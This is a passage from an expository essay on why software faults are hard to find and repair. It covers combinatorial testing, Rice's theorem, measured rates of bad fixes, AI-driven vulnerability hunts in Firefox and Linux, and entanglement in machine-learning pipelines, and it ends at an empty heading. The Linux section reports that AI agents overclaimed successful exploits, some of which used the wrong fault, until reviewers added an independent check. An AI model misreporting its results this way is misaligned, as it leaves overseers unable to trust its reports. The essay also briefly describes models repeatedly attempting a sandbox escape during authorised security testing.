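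A system with sixty parts has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations of working and broken parts, the same as the number of combinations of the shop's sixty settings. But if only one or two parts are broken, there are 1,830 possibilities, and eleven measurements would be enough if each halved the remaining possibilities. However many parts are broken, sixty tests would be enough if engineers could test each part separately. An exponential number of possible explanations therefore doesn't necessarily require an exponential number of measurements.

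De Kleer and Williams assumed that the design was correct and looked for parts that departed from it, but a software fault is usually in the design. They mention debugging programs as a possible use, but that requires a correct description of what each module should do. They also assumed that no part's behaviour changes with time, which excludes intermittent faults. Later researchers relaxed this assumption. In *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Abreu and van Gemund describe methods that give each faulty part some probability of behaving correctly and estimate that probability from the observations.

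### What theory rules out

Some mathematical results seem to prove the pessimists right. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do and not how their code looks. Under *Rice's theorem*, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

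The shop's £50 fault shows why. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever charge for delivery on a £50 order. They could take any program, such as one that searches for a number with some rare property, and build a shop that runs the search first and starts taking orders, with the faulty comparison, only if the search ends. The shop would overcharge only if the search finished, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it ever does. The same method would work for any other program, but Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

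The theorem rules out a single procedure that always gives the right answer for every program. It allows checkers that sometimes return "don't know" and checkers that always answer but sometimes raise false alarms, and engineers use both. People can also prove facts about particular programs, as the seL4 team did. The theorem doesn't apply to any single program, because either "yes" or "no" is the right answer for that program, and a trivial procedure that prints the right word exists even if people don't know which word it is.

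Debugging is also an easier problem than the one Rice considered. His theorem is about everything a program might do, while a maintainer usually starts with one failure that has already happened. If a program overcharged a customer, for example, that run lasted a finite time, and if the maintainer can replay it, she can follow it step by step to the point where it went wrong.

Other results concern time. Finding the smallest set of broken parts that explains a set of observations is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method for such problems that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Siddiqi and Huang point out that the number of possible diagnoses can itself grow exponentially with the number of parts, although only one of them is true. (Researchers have proved related hardness results for neural networks.)

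But the system a maintainer has to repair may be much easier to diagnose than the worst case. If a system has 1,000 parts and at most two are broken, there are 500,500 possibilities, which a computer can check quickly. With at most three, there are about 167 million. With exactly ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³, too many to check one by one. So the difficulty comes mainly from the number of simultaneous faults. Engineers can also use methods that don't guarantee a complete answer. *Computing Multiple Minimal Diagnoses* presents an algorithm called SAFARI that gains speed by accepting that it may miss some explanations. Problems of this hard kind have also been solved exactly, as when researchers found the provably smallest set of tests for a system with 1,179 options.

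Theory shows that no tool can find every fault in every program, but a claim that a particular system is beyond diagnosis needs evidence about that system.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Some of that evidence comes from counting the conditions that must hold at the same time before a fault causes a failure. As with the shop's sixty settings, this number largely determines how hard a failure is to reproduce. Kuhn (2012) describes a medical device that failed only when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. In code, a fault like this sits inside two nested "if" statements, and a test reaches it only by satisfying both conditions.

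*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a large system that NASA was building to store and analyse scientific data. It compared these with earlier studies of other software, including one of 342 recalls of medical devices in the United States. Only 109 of the recall records gave enough detail, and in 97% of those, one or two conditions were enough to cause the failure. The most complicated failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions.

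Kuhn and colleagues found no sign that the faults surviving in finished products are the obscure ones, though they had expected this because testing should have removed the rest. Failures in the NASA project, which was still in development, took more conditions to trigger than failures in the medical devices already on the market. Some famous disasters also had simple triggers. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because it flew faster horizontally than the Ariane 4, whose speeds the software could handle. A zero in one database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown.

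Later work has mostly agreed. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary by the American standards institute where Kuhn worked, adds a study of network security and one of an aircraft collision-avoidance module in which researchers had planted the faults. It again finds a maximum of between four and six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the maximum at six across thousands of failure reports. Kuhn took part in much of this research, so it isn't fully independent. But other researchers found much the same pattern in the studies of Linux options and JHipster described earlier.

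A failure that depends on only six conditions can still take many tests to find. If each condition is an on-off setting, a random configuration has a 1 in 64 chance of meeting all six, and 293 tries give a 99% chance of seeing the failure. If each condition requires one particular value out of ten, the chance per try falls to one in a million, and the tester needs 4.6 million tries for the same 99% chance. Systematic tests do better than random ones. For a system with twenty inputs of ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four inputs, compared with 10²⁰ for all twenty. They caution that this approach may work less well for software in which the order of events matters.

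Like the Linux figures, these numbers cover only failures that somebody has explained, so they probably make software look somewhat better than it is. About two thirds of the medical recalls lacked enough detail to show how many conditions the failure needed. A defect that needs few conditions to cause a failure can still be hard to find. Microsoft's load tests missed one that needed only three to bring down its email service.

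Even so, the studies are the best evidence against the most pessimistic claim about diagnosis. They suggest that failures rarely require twenty or thirty conditions at once. If failures typically did, finding their causes would often be impossible in practice.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

All these methods depend on knowing something about the system, such as which version worked or what each part should output. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined what happens when researchers have complete data but set aside what they know about the design. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors connect. A simulation based on this work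 can reproduce the state of every transistor and wire while the chip runs a game.

Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were a brain, and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They disabled the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study damage to parts of a brain, and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any of a further 186 stopped only one game. These 186 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not, so a researcher who concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

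Other standard methods also gave plausible but unhelpful results. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, but none had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly detected that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

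None of the methods found the organisation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out using units such as an adder. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates of a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording had data on every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes a second, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure.

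Some neuroscientists thought the comparison with brains unfair. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. For repair, the more important reply is that an engineer would instead debug a chip by starting from its design hierarchy. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that an electrical engineer would describe the processor as modules and submodules. If the chip adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the engineer can test the adder with known inputs, then its one-bit adders, then the gates in the faulty one. If each check ruled out half the remaining transistors, twelve checks would narrow 3,510 down to one.

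This works because people built the chip to make it possible. Vigji, in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, observes that designers deliberately separated the layers of a computer, so that each depends on a stable interface to the next and not on its internal details. Jonas and Kording write that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had also controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

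Jonas and Kording never broke the chip and asked anyone to mend it, so their study doesn't measure how hard repair is. Mending it could have been easier than understanding it in one respect. With a working chip beside the broken one, a technician could run the same program on both and compare them until she found a transistor that behaved differently, without knowing what an adder is. This wouldn't work for a mistake in the design, because both chips would contain it. Most software faults are like this, since every copy of a program has the same ones. To find them, a maintainer needs to know what the parts are supposed to do, and she can't learn that from even a complete record of what they actually do.

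## Whether repairs outpace new faults

Finding a fault is useful only if correcting it leaves the system with fewer faults. By the formula N/(1−r), this requires r, the average number of new faults introduced per repair, to be below 1. Brooks could only guess at r, but researchers have since measured it from the repair records of several large systems.

### Measured values of r

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over twelve years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. An incorrect fix may create a new fault or fail to remove the old one. Both require another repair, so this share can stand in for r. A system with 1,000 faults would then need between 1,174 and 1,323 repairs. The true figures are probably higher,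 because the study could not count incorrect fixes that nobody had noticed.

Repairs went wrong most often when the fault involved *concurrency* (several tasks running at once), as the race condition behind the AWS outage did. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of concurrency fixes were incorrect, but even at that rate, fixing 1,000 faults takes only 1,639 repairs. The people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code, and 27% of these fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved. Brooks had blamed junior programmers for faulty repairs for much the same reason. If he was right, r depends partly on who does the repairing, and an owner can lower it by keeping experienced staff.

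Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for fixes that caused regressions, which then needed fixes of their own. They collected 1,579 regressions from 57 versions of the Linux kernel and matched them with the changes that had caused or fixed them. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (3.9%) introduced another. One chain began with a crash in the code that manages graphics memory on Intel chipsets. The first fix failed to detect the size of that memory on an older chipset, and the fix for that problem was also wrong. The driver's main developer wrote that he would "like to avoid a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The developers needed 290 days to finish the repairs.

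If r were 0.9, more than half of all first faults would lead to chains of seven or more faults, but no chain in Linux had more than three. The 3.9% is probably too low, since it covers only regressions that were reported and that the researchers could trace to a change. Chains were rare, but a fault on one took 2.4 times as long to close as an isolated regression, and in one version of the kernel chains accounted for 43.6% of the total time that regressions stayed open.

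Xiao and colleagues found that 83% of the chains stayed within one subsystem, which offers some support for modular design. Most of the faults involved device drivers, power management and other hardware-dependent code, which developers can rarely test on all the affected machines. In 2017, Frank Li and Vern Paxson found low failure rates for security fixes in the open-source projects they studied. Nearly 5% of the fixes harmed the software, and 7% failed to close the vulnerability completely.

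| Repairs studied | Approximate r | Repairs needed for 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections of regressions in Linux | 0.04 | 1,040 |
| Security fixes in open-source projects | up to 0.12 | up to 1,136 |
| Fixes to released operating systems | 0.15 to 0.24 | 1,174 to 1,323 |
| Concurrency fixes in the same systems | 0.39 | 1,639 |

These systems contain millions of lines of code, so size alone has not pushed r near 1. It is harder to tell whether r rises slowly with size. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, suggests that stricter review may have kept the number of faults entering the kernel roughly constant while the amount of new code grew. It also warns that developers now label their fixes more consistently, which changes the count even if the actual number of faults stays the same.

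The sample is biased in the optimists' favour because researchers study projects that are still maintained and keep good records. If a payroll system reached an r of 1, its owner would probably stop changing it or abandon it, and nobody would publish a study of its fixes.

### Old faults and new code

An r well below 1 doesn't guarantee that the stock of faults shrinks, because programmers also add faults when they write new features. If new features bring *a* faults a month and maintainers make *k* repairs a month, the stock shrinks only if

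k(1−r) > a.

Suppose each repair introduces an average of 0.2 new faults (r = 0.2) and new features add 40 faults a month. Maintainers who make 30 repairs a month remove a net 24 faults, so the system gains 16 faults a month. They need to make more than 50 repairs a month to reduce the number of faults.

Nobody can count undiscovered faults, so researchers look at how the rate of discovery changes. Most of this work concerns *vulnerabilities*, faults that an attacker can exploit, because public databases list them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined the records for several operating systems and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in each had stayed constant for years. A constant rate would suggest that many vulnerabilities remained. In that case, he argued, publishing one would tell attackers about it without noticeably reducing the number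 left for them to find.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it and found that 62% were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became significantly rarer over the period, but slowly, since their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

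The two results are compatible. Suppose reports of old vulnerabilities in a system fall from 20 a year to 10, while reports of vulnerabilities in newly written code rise from none to 10. The total stays at 20, so anyone who looks only at it will see no improvement. To see whether repair is working, a researcher has to find out when each fault was introduced.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated such dates on a large scale in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). Vulnerabilities in the open-source projects they examined survived for about four years on average, ranging from roughly two years in the Chromium browser to seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, so with a mean of four years, about 37% of vulnerabilities would survive for more than four years, 8% for more than ten and 0.7% for more than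 twenty. But the average includes only discovered vulnerabilities, and undiscovered ones may be much older.

The rate at which researchers find faults can also fall because they have lost interest, or jump because they have a better tool, as happened in 2026.

### 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security faults a month in Firefox throughout 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Firefox 150, released that month, included fixes for 271 faults that Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model.

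Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to report problems in risky code, but so many of the reports were wrong that checking them wasn't worthwhile. In February 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, went through nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files. It produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as security faults, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity faults Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

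The engineers then built a system that required the model to demonstrate the faults it reported. They gave each copy of the model a virtual machine and one file to investigate. When the model identified a possible fault, it wrote a test case, such as a web page, and ran it in Firefox. If the browser misbehaved, anyone could use the test case to reproduce the failure; otherwise, the model could drop the idea or try another. The system extended Mozilla's existing setup for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until something breaks. Engineers still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each fault was, and write, review and release a correction, and more than 100 people contributed code.

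One of the faults had been for 20 years in the code that transforms XML documents. Another, 15 years old, appeared only when a test case combined unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser, including a limit on how deeply one operation can nest inside others. A third required only a very small page. In HTML, a table cell can span several rows, and a span of 0 means all the rows that remain. If a table with such a cell had more than 65,535 rows, the cell's span could get past the check on its size and overflow the field that stored it. The fault needs only these two conditions, but fuzzers had missed it for years, presumably because random pages hardly ever have that many rows.

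Researchers had found several ways to break out of Firefox's *sandbox*, the restricted process in which it runs a website, by altering the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter the templates in the browser's privileged process, instead of correcting these faults one at a time. Mozilla later saw in the logs that the models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. The formula N/(1−r) does not account for such a repair, because it assumes that each repair removes one fault.

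The count of 423 fixes isn't enough to calculate r, because it doesn't include the number of new faults the fixes introduced. At the rates Li and Paxson found for security fixes, about 50 of the 423 would be incomplete or harmful, which would still leave a net gain of more than 370 in one month.

### "Complex, but not arbitrarily complex"

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues from the campaign's results that Firefox could run out of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't know about. Mozilla describes Firefox as "complex, but not arbitrarily complex" because its modular design is meant to let people reason about whether it is correct. The models had also found no fault that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla therefore concluded that "the defects are finite" and that people would soon be able to find them all.

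Rescorla could have accepted that a program's defects are finite, since any program of finite length has a finite number of wrong instructions, but he doubted that people were finding them fast enough to make a noticeable difference. The evidence that no fault is beyond human understanding covers only faults that somebody has found, as do the surveys of how many conditions a failure needs.

The campaign also dealt with faults that are unusually easy to find. Many of Firefox's vulnerabilities are mistakes in handling memory, which standard tools can detect automatically when a test triggers them. Errors in Canada's Phoenix pay system would be harder to find, because the program would run normally and print a wrong amount that only someone who knew the relevant pay rules could recognize.

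Mozilla also warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of a program's code, the program may outgrow human comprehension, and its faults may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla calls human comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain". Its claim that AI can keep a program repairable therefore applies only to programs whose engineers have kept the parts separate enough to understand, a condition Simon might also have set.

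### What the autumn releases contained

A later search suggests that the spring campaign left more than a few vulnerabilities behind. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, and said its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown faults in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, says the model found them even after several generations of earlier models had helped to harden the browser. The model also showed that 30 known faults were more serious than people had thought, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws*.

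Nine days before the announcement, Mozilla released Firefox 159 with 167 security fixes, 108 of them for high-severity faults. The 81 and the 167 are different counts that may overlap. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mozilla's own staff reported 102 of the 167, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. If Mozilla credits OpenAI's discoveries to OpenAI, at most 41 of the 81 can be in Firefox 159. Firefox 158, released two weeks earlier, credited nine more to an OpenAI researcher. Even if all 50 belong to the 81, at least 31 must have gone into other releases or still have been awaiting one.

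The age of these faults matters more than their number. Mozilla still sends security fixes to some older versions of Firefox, which can be used to roughly date the faults. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports that the accompanying updates corrected 145 faults in version 153, from July 2026, and 80 in version 115, from July 2023. If these are largely the same faults as in Firefox 159, nearly half of the 167 had been in the browser for more than three years, and only about 22 had entered since July 2026. This evidence is indirect, and Mozilla may not have carried every fix back to the older versions, in which case more of the faults were old.

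The spring campaign had therefore probably missed most of the faults in Firefox 159, which is evidence against the idea that this first big search had found nearly everything. But it also suggests that Firefox's programmers were removing faults much faster than they were adding them. The figure of 22 is likely to be an underestimate, though, because the newest faults have had the least time to be found.

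The figure of 167 is not comparable with those for earlier releases, because Mozilla has changed how it lists vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains that Mozilla used to combine all the memory faults its own staff found into one public entry, with a single identifier called a CVE, and now publishes an entry for each. If all 102 of the faults that its staff reported in Firefox 159 had gone into one entry, the list would have had 66 entries instead of 167. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, so each should contain fewer fixes. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that companies need not assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they discover themselves, so CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security. The April figure of 423 counts bugs fixed over a month, so it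 is not directly comparable with these counts of entries.

### 948 faults in Linux

OpenAI ran a similar search on the Linux kernel in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the system "validated and generated patches for 948" vulnerabilities, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. News reports disagreed about what the search had produced. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), refers to attacks, while TechRadar's, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, refers to repairs.

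The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. One group of AI agents picked out the roughly 7% that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security, and a second group searched that code for faults. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected fault and then to write an *exploit*, a program that uses the fault to take control.

| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected faults | 2,308 |
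| Faults that the agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Separate faults behind those exploits | 948 |
| Faults that were previously unknown | 588 |

The figure of 948 counts faults. The agents produced at least one exploit and one proposed patch for each fault, and there were more exploits than faults because several exploits could use the same fault. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) describes the patches as proposals for Linux's maintainers to evaluate, so they were not yet repairs. OpenAI had forwarded 304 critical findings with patches by early November, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, which also gives the figure of 588.

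These are a company's claims about a product it was about to sell, and TechRadar thought the report read like marketing. Some have outside support. When OpenAI finished its analysis, the maintainers had already corrected 61 of the faults, and 299 were under public discussion. The agents' own accounts needed checking. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different fault from the intended one. OpenAI then added an independent check.

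A run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found 166 exploitable faults. Three months later, after extensive repairs to the kernel, the new model found more than five times as many. The count can rise even if repairs reduce the total number of faults, because a better tool detects a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a system has 5,000 faults, and maintainers correct the 250 found by a tool that detects 5% of them. A better tool that detects 25% of the remaining 4,750 will find about 1,190, almost five times as many as the first tool found. When tools improve this quickly, a rising count shows very little about whether the faults are running out.

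Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The same method gives a better idea of how many faults are still unknown. Of the 948 faults OpenAI found, other people already knew of 360, or 38%. If OpenAI's search were a fair sample, other people would have known of 38% of all such faults. But searchers often use similar models, which tend to find the same faults, so the true share was probably lower. The estimate also leaves out faults that no current tool can find.

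The search cost about $1.2 million in computing, or $1,280 per fault. Halpern argued that software has bugs because buyers won't pay to remove them, but a large company or a government could afford this search. The price doesn't include the maintainers' time. If a maintainer needs two hours to review a patch, 948 patches take one person a working year. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities corrected in each Linux release has risen from about 500, where it had been for several years, to nearly 2,000.

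Hurried reviews would raise r. Yin and colleagues found that 14.8% to 24.4% of ordinary fixes were incorrect. At that rate, between 140 and 231 of the 948 patches would need further repairs. The exploits should help, since a reviewer can run one against the corrected kernel to check whether the patch has closed the hole. That test does not show whether the patch has broken something else.

OpenAI also describes a system that extracts the pattern behind each past vulnerability and searches other code for the same mistake. Security engineers confirm the results by hand. If one misunderstanding has caused thirty similar faults, a maintainer who finds the pattern can correct them all without waiting for each one to cause a failure.

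### Code that models write

Language models can introduce faults as well as find them. If programmers use them to produce twice as much code with the same number of faults per line, *a* doubles, and maintainers have to make twice as many repairs to keep up. If the new code is also more tightly coupled, *r* rises and each repair achieves less. Mozilla's footnote describes this danger.

Some evidence for this comes from open-source projects. In 2025 Hao He and colleagues compared GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the advantage soon faded. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers, and both increases lasted. The researchers concluded that these increases were a major reason why the projects slowed down again. This is close to what Belady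 and Lehman's models predict for a team that adds modules faster than it can maintain them. However, complexity and warnings are only indirect signs of faults, and newer tools have since overtaken the ones studied.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026), by Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues, tests AI agents that repeatedly extend their own programs. Each agent writes a program for an initial set of requirements, then modifies it as new requirements arrive. The benchmark measures how much of the code is redundant and how much of its complexity is concentrated in a few overloaded functions. Redundancy increased in about nine out of ten runs, and the concentration of complexity increased in about eight out of ten. Human-written projects changed much less over time. When the researchers told the agents to write tidier code, the code started out better but still deteriorated.

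Nobody reviewed the agents' work in this test or asked them to reorganise it, and under Lehman's second law that kind of neglect lets complexity grow. Human programmers who never tidied up would probably produce a mess too. An agent might tidy the code as cheaply as it wrote it, if its owner asked and could tell whether the tidying had worked. But owners may not ask, because untidy code that passes its tests looks finished.

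AI can therefore increase both sides of k(1−r) > a. So far, the evidence that it speeds up repair is clearer than the evidence that it adds faults, but the evidence on repair comes from Firefox and Linux, two projects with expert maintainers and strict review. Many programs that AI now writes have neither, so they may get more code without getting more repairs.

### Rewriting instead of repairing

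An owner can also replace a program instead of repairing it. Brooks thought every ageing system would eventually need replacing, though Weizenbaum doubted that owners could manage it. A rewrite removes all the old faults, including those nobody has found, but it also discards years of corrections whose reasons may never have been written down.

New code also tends to have more faults than old code. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google estimated from the exponential pattern of vulnerability lifetimes that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A team that rewrites everything at once therefore replaces its old code with code that tends to have more faults. The developers of Google's Android operating system mostly left old code alone and wrote more of their new code in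 languages, such as Rust, that prevent most memory faults. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that involved memory fell from 76% to 24%.

Rewriting makes more sense if the new language prevents a kind of fault that keeps returning. Of the 167 faults in Firefox 159, 97 were *use-after-free* faults, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Rust's normal rules prevent these, but would not necessarily have prevented the other 70. Mozilla has led the way in adopting Rust, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, especially as Rust helps with only certain kinds of vulnerability.

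Jarred Sumner's port of Bun in July 2026 is an example of the other choice. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. A *port* replaces a program's code but keeps its behaviour. This makes it easier to check than most rewrites, because programmers can compare the outputs of the old and new versions, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. The comparison exposes mistakes in the translation, but not faults copied from the old program.

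Faults came to light in Bun after the port. To judge whether the port was worthwhile, someone would have to separate the faults already in the old code from those the translation introduced, then compare the new faults with the ones the port removed.

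## Whether machine learning pipelines can be tested part by part

A maintainer can test a module by itself only if somebody has written down what it should do. A *machine learning pipeline* is a chain of programs in which each works on the previous one's output. Some of these programs are models that learned their behaviour from examples, and nobody has a complete description of what they should do. The models may also have learned from one another's outputs, including the mistakes in them.

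### Tests that end in a percentage

Suppose the shop adds a model that estimates whether an order is fraudulent. The programmers can state the right delivery charge for any order, but not whether the order is fraudulent. If they had a rule for telling fraudulent orders from honest ones, they would have programmed it instead of using a model. Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that people need machine learning exactly where they can't express the behaviour they want in ordinary program logic.

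The programmers test the model on past orders whose outcomes they know and measure the percentage it gets right. If they accept a model that is right on 950 of 1,000 orders, one wrong answer is no longer evidence of a fault. If a new version gets 940 right, it may be worse or the difference may be chance, and finding out which could take thousands more orders.

An average can also hide a failure. If 2% of orders come from islands and the new version gets all of them wrong, it can still score 98% overall. Sculley and colleagues suggest measuring each slice of the data separately. That works if somebody thinks to treat island orders as a slice. Even then, a sample of 1,000 orders would include only about 20 from islands.

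### Changing anything changes everything

*Entanglement* means that learned parts depend on one another's exact behaviour, including their errors. Sculley and colleagues first describe it inside a single model that combines many input signals. If a programmer adds or removes a signal, or changes how the shop measures one, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others. They write that "No inputs are ever really independent" and call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle, which also covers the choice of training data and the settings that control learning.

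The same thing happens between models. Suppose a greenhouse has a sensor model that turns a sensor's signal into a temperature and always reads 2 degrees high. A room model uses this reading to estimate the temperature of the whole room. Engineers trained the room model on the sensor model's readings and the true temperatures, so it learned to subtract 2. If somebody corrects the sensor model, the room model still subtracts 2, and the final estimate is 2 degrees low. The table shows what happens when the true temperature is 20 degrees.

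| Sensor model | Room model | Sensor reading | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 22 | 20 |
| Corrected | Original | 20 | 18 |
| Original | Retrained for the corrected sensor model | 22 | 22 |
| Corrected | Retrained for the corrected sensor model | 20 | 20 |

Testing the parts separately would be misleading here. The corrected sensor model passes its test for the first time. The original room model still passes its own test, because that test uses readings recorded from the old sensor model. Only a test of the two models together reveals the failure. The repair itself was correct, but it caused a regression, so it counts towards the new-fault rate r.

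Sculley and colleagues describe how a team can build a stack of such dependencies. The team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and trains a small model to correct the first one's output. Later it adds another correction on top. This can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the system worse.

Models that vote can have the same problem. Suppose three fraud models judge ten orders and the majority decides. Model A is wrong about orders 1 and 2, B about 3 and 4, and C about 5 and 6, so the vote is right every time. A retrained version of A is wrong only about order 3. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but A and B now outvote C on order 3, so the vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

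Conventional programs can also depend on one another's mistakes, but a programmer who subtracts 2 to correct for a bad sensor leaves a line of code that a colleague can find, and standard tools list which modules use which. Sculley and colleagues found that such tools are much rarer for data. They warn of "undeclared consumers", which are other teams' systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. The maintainers therefore can't test how a change would affect those systems. The paper draws on Google's experience and gives no measurements, so it explains how repairs can go wrong in this way but not how often they do.

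### Captions for a thousand images

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured how improving one part of a system affects the whole. Their system wrote captions for photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for what was in the image, using a 1,000-word vocabulary. A language model turned those words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the image.

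Building a better detector takes a lot of engineering, so the researchers simulated one. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to correct the detector's word lists for 1,000 images by adding or removing objects and activities. They then fed the corrected lists to the unchanged language model and asked workers to rate the resulting captions. Workers simulated a better language model by striking out captions that made no sense or read badly, without seeing the image. They simulated a better reranker by picking up to three of its top ten captions, and the majority's choice became the new caption. Correcting all three parts and rating the results cost $1,850.

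| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the word lists better and the captions slightly worse, whether or not workers had also corrected the objects. Differences of about one percentage point could be chance, but individual images show how a correction can make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When the list contained only the right words, the language model, which gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person that was less accurate than the original.

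It was also hard to attribute errors to a single part. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. A better version of any one of these parts might have prevented the error.

The averages support the modular view more than these examples do. Correcting the detector, the language model and the reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total. Correcting all three together gained 29.1. So the parts behaved, on average, almost as if they were independent, and engineers could have made most of the gains one part at a time. But they would have needed to test the whole system to know where to start, because the designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker.

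The method works only if people can read and correct what passes between the parts. They can do this with word lists and sentences, but not with the long lists of numbers that some models pass to one another.

### Three faults around one model

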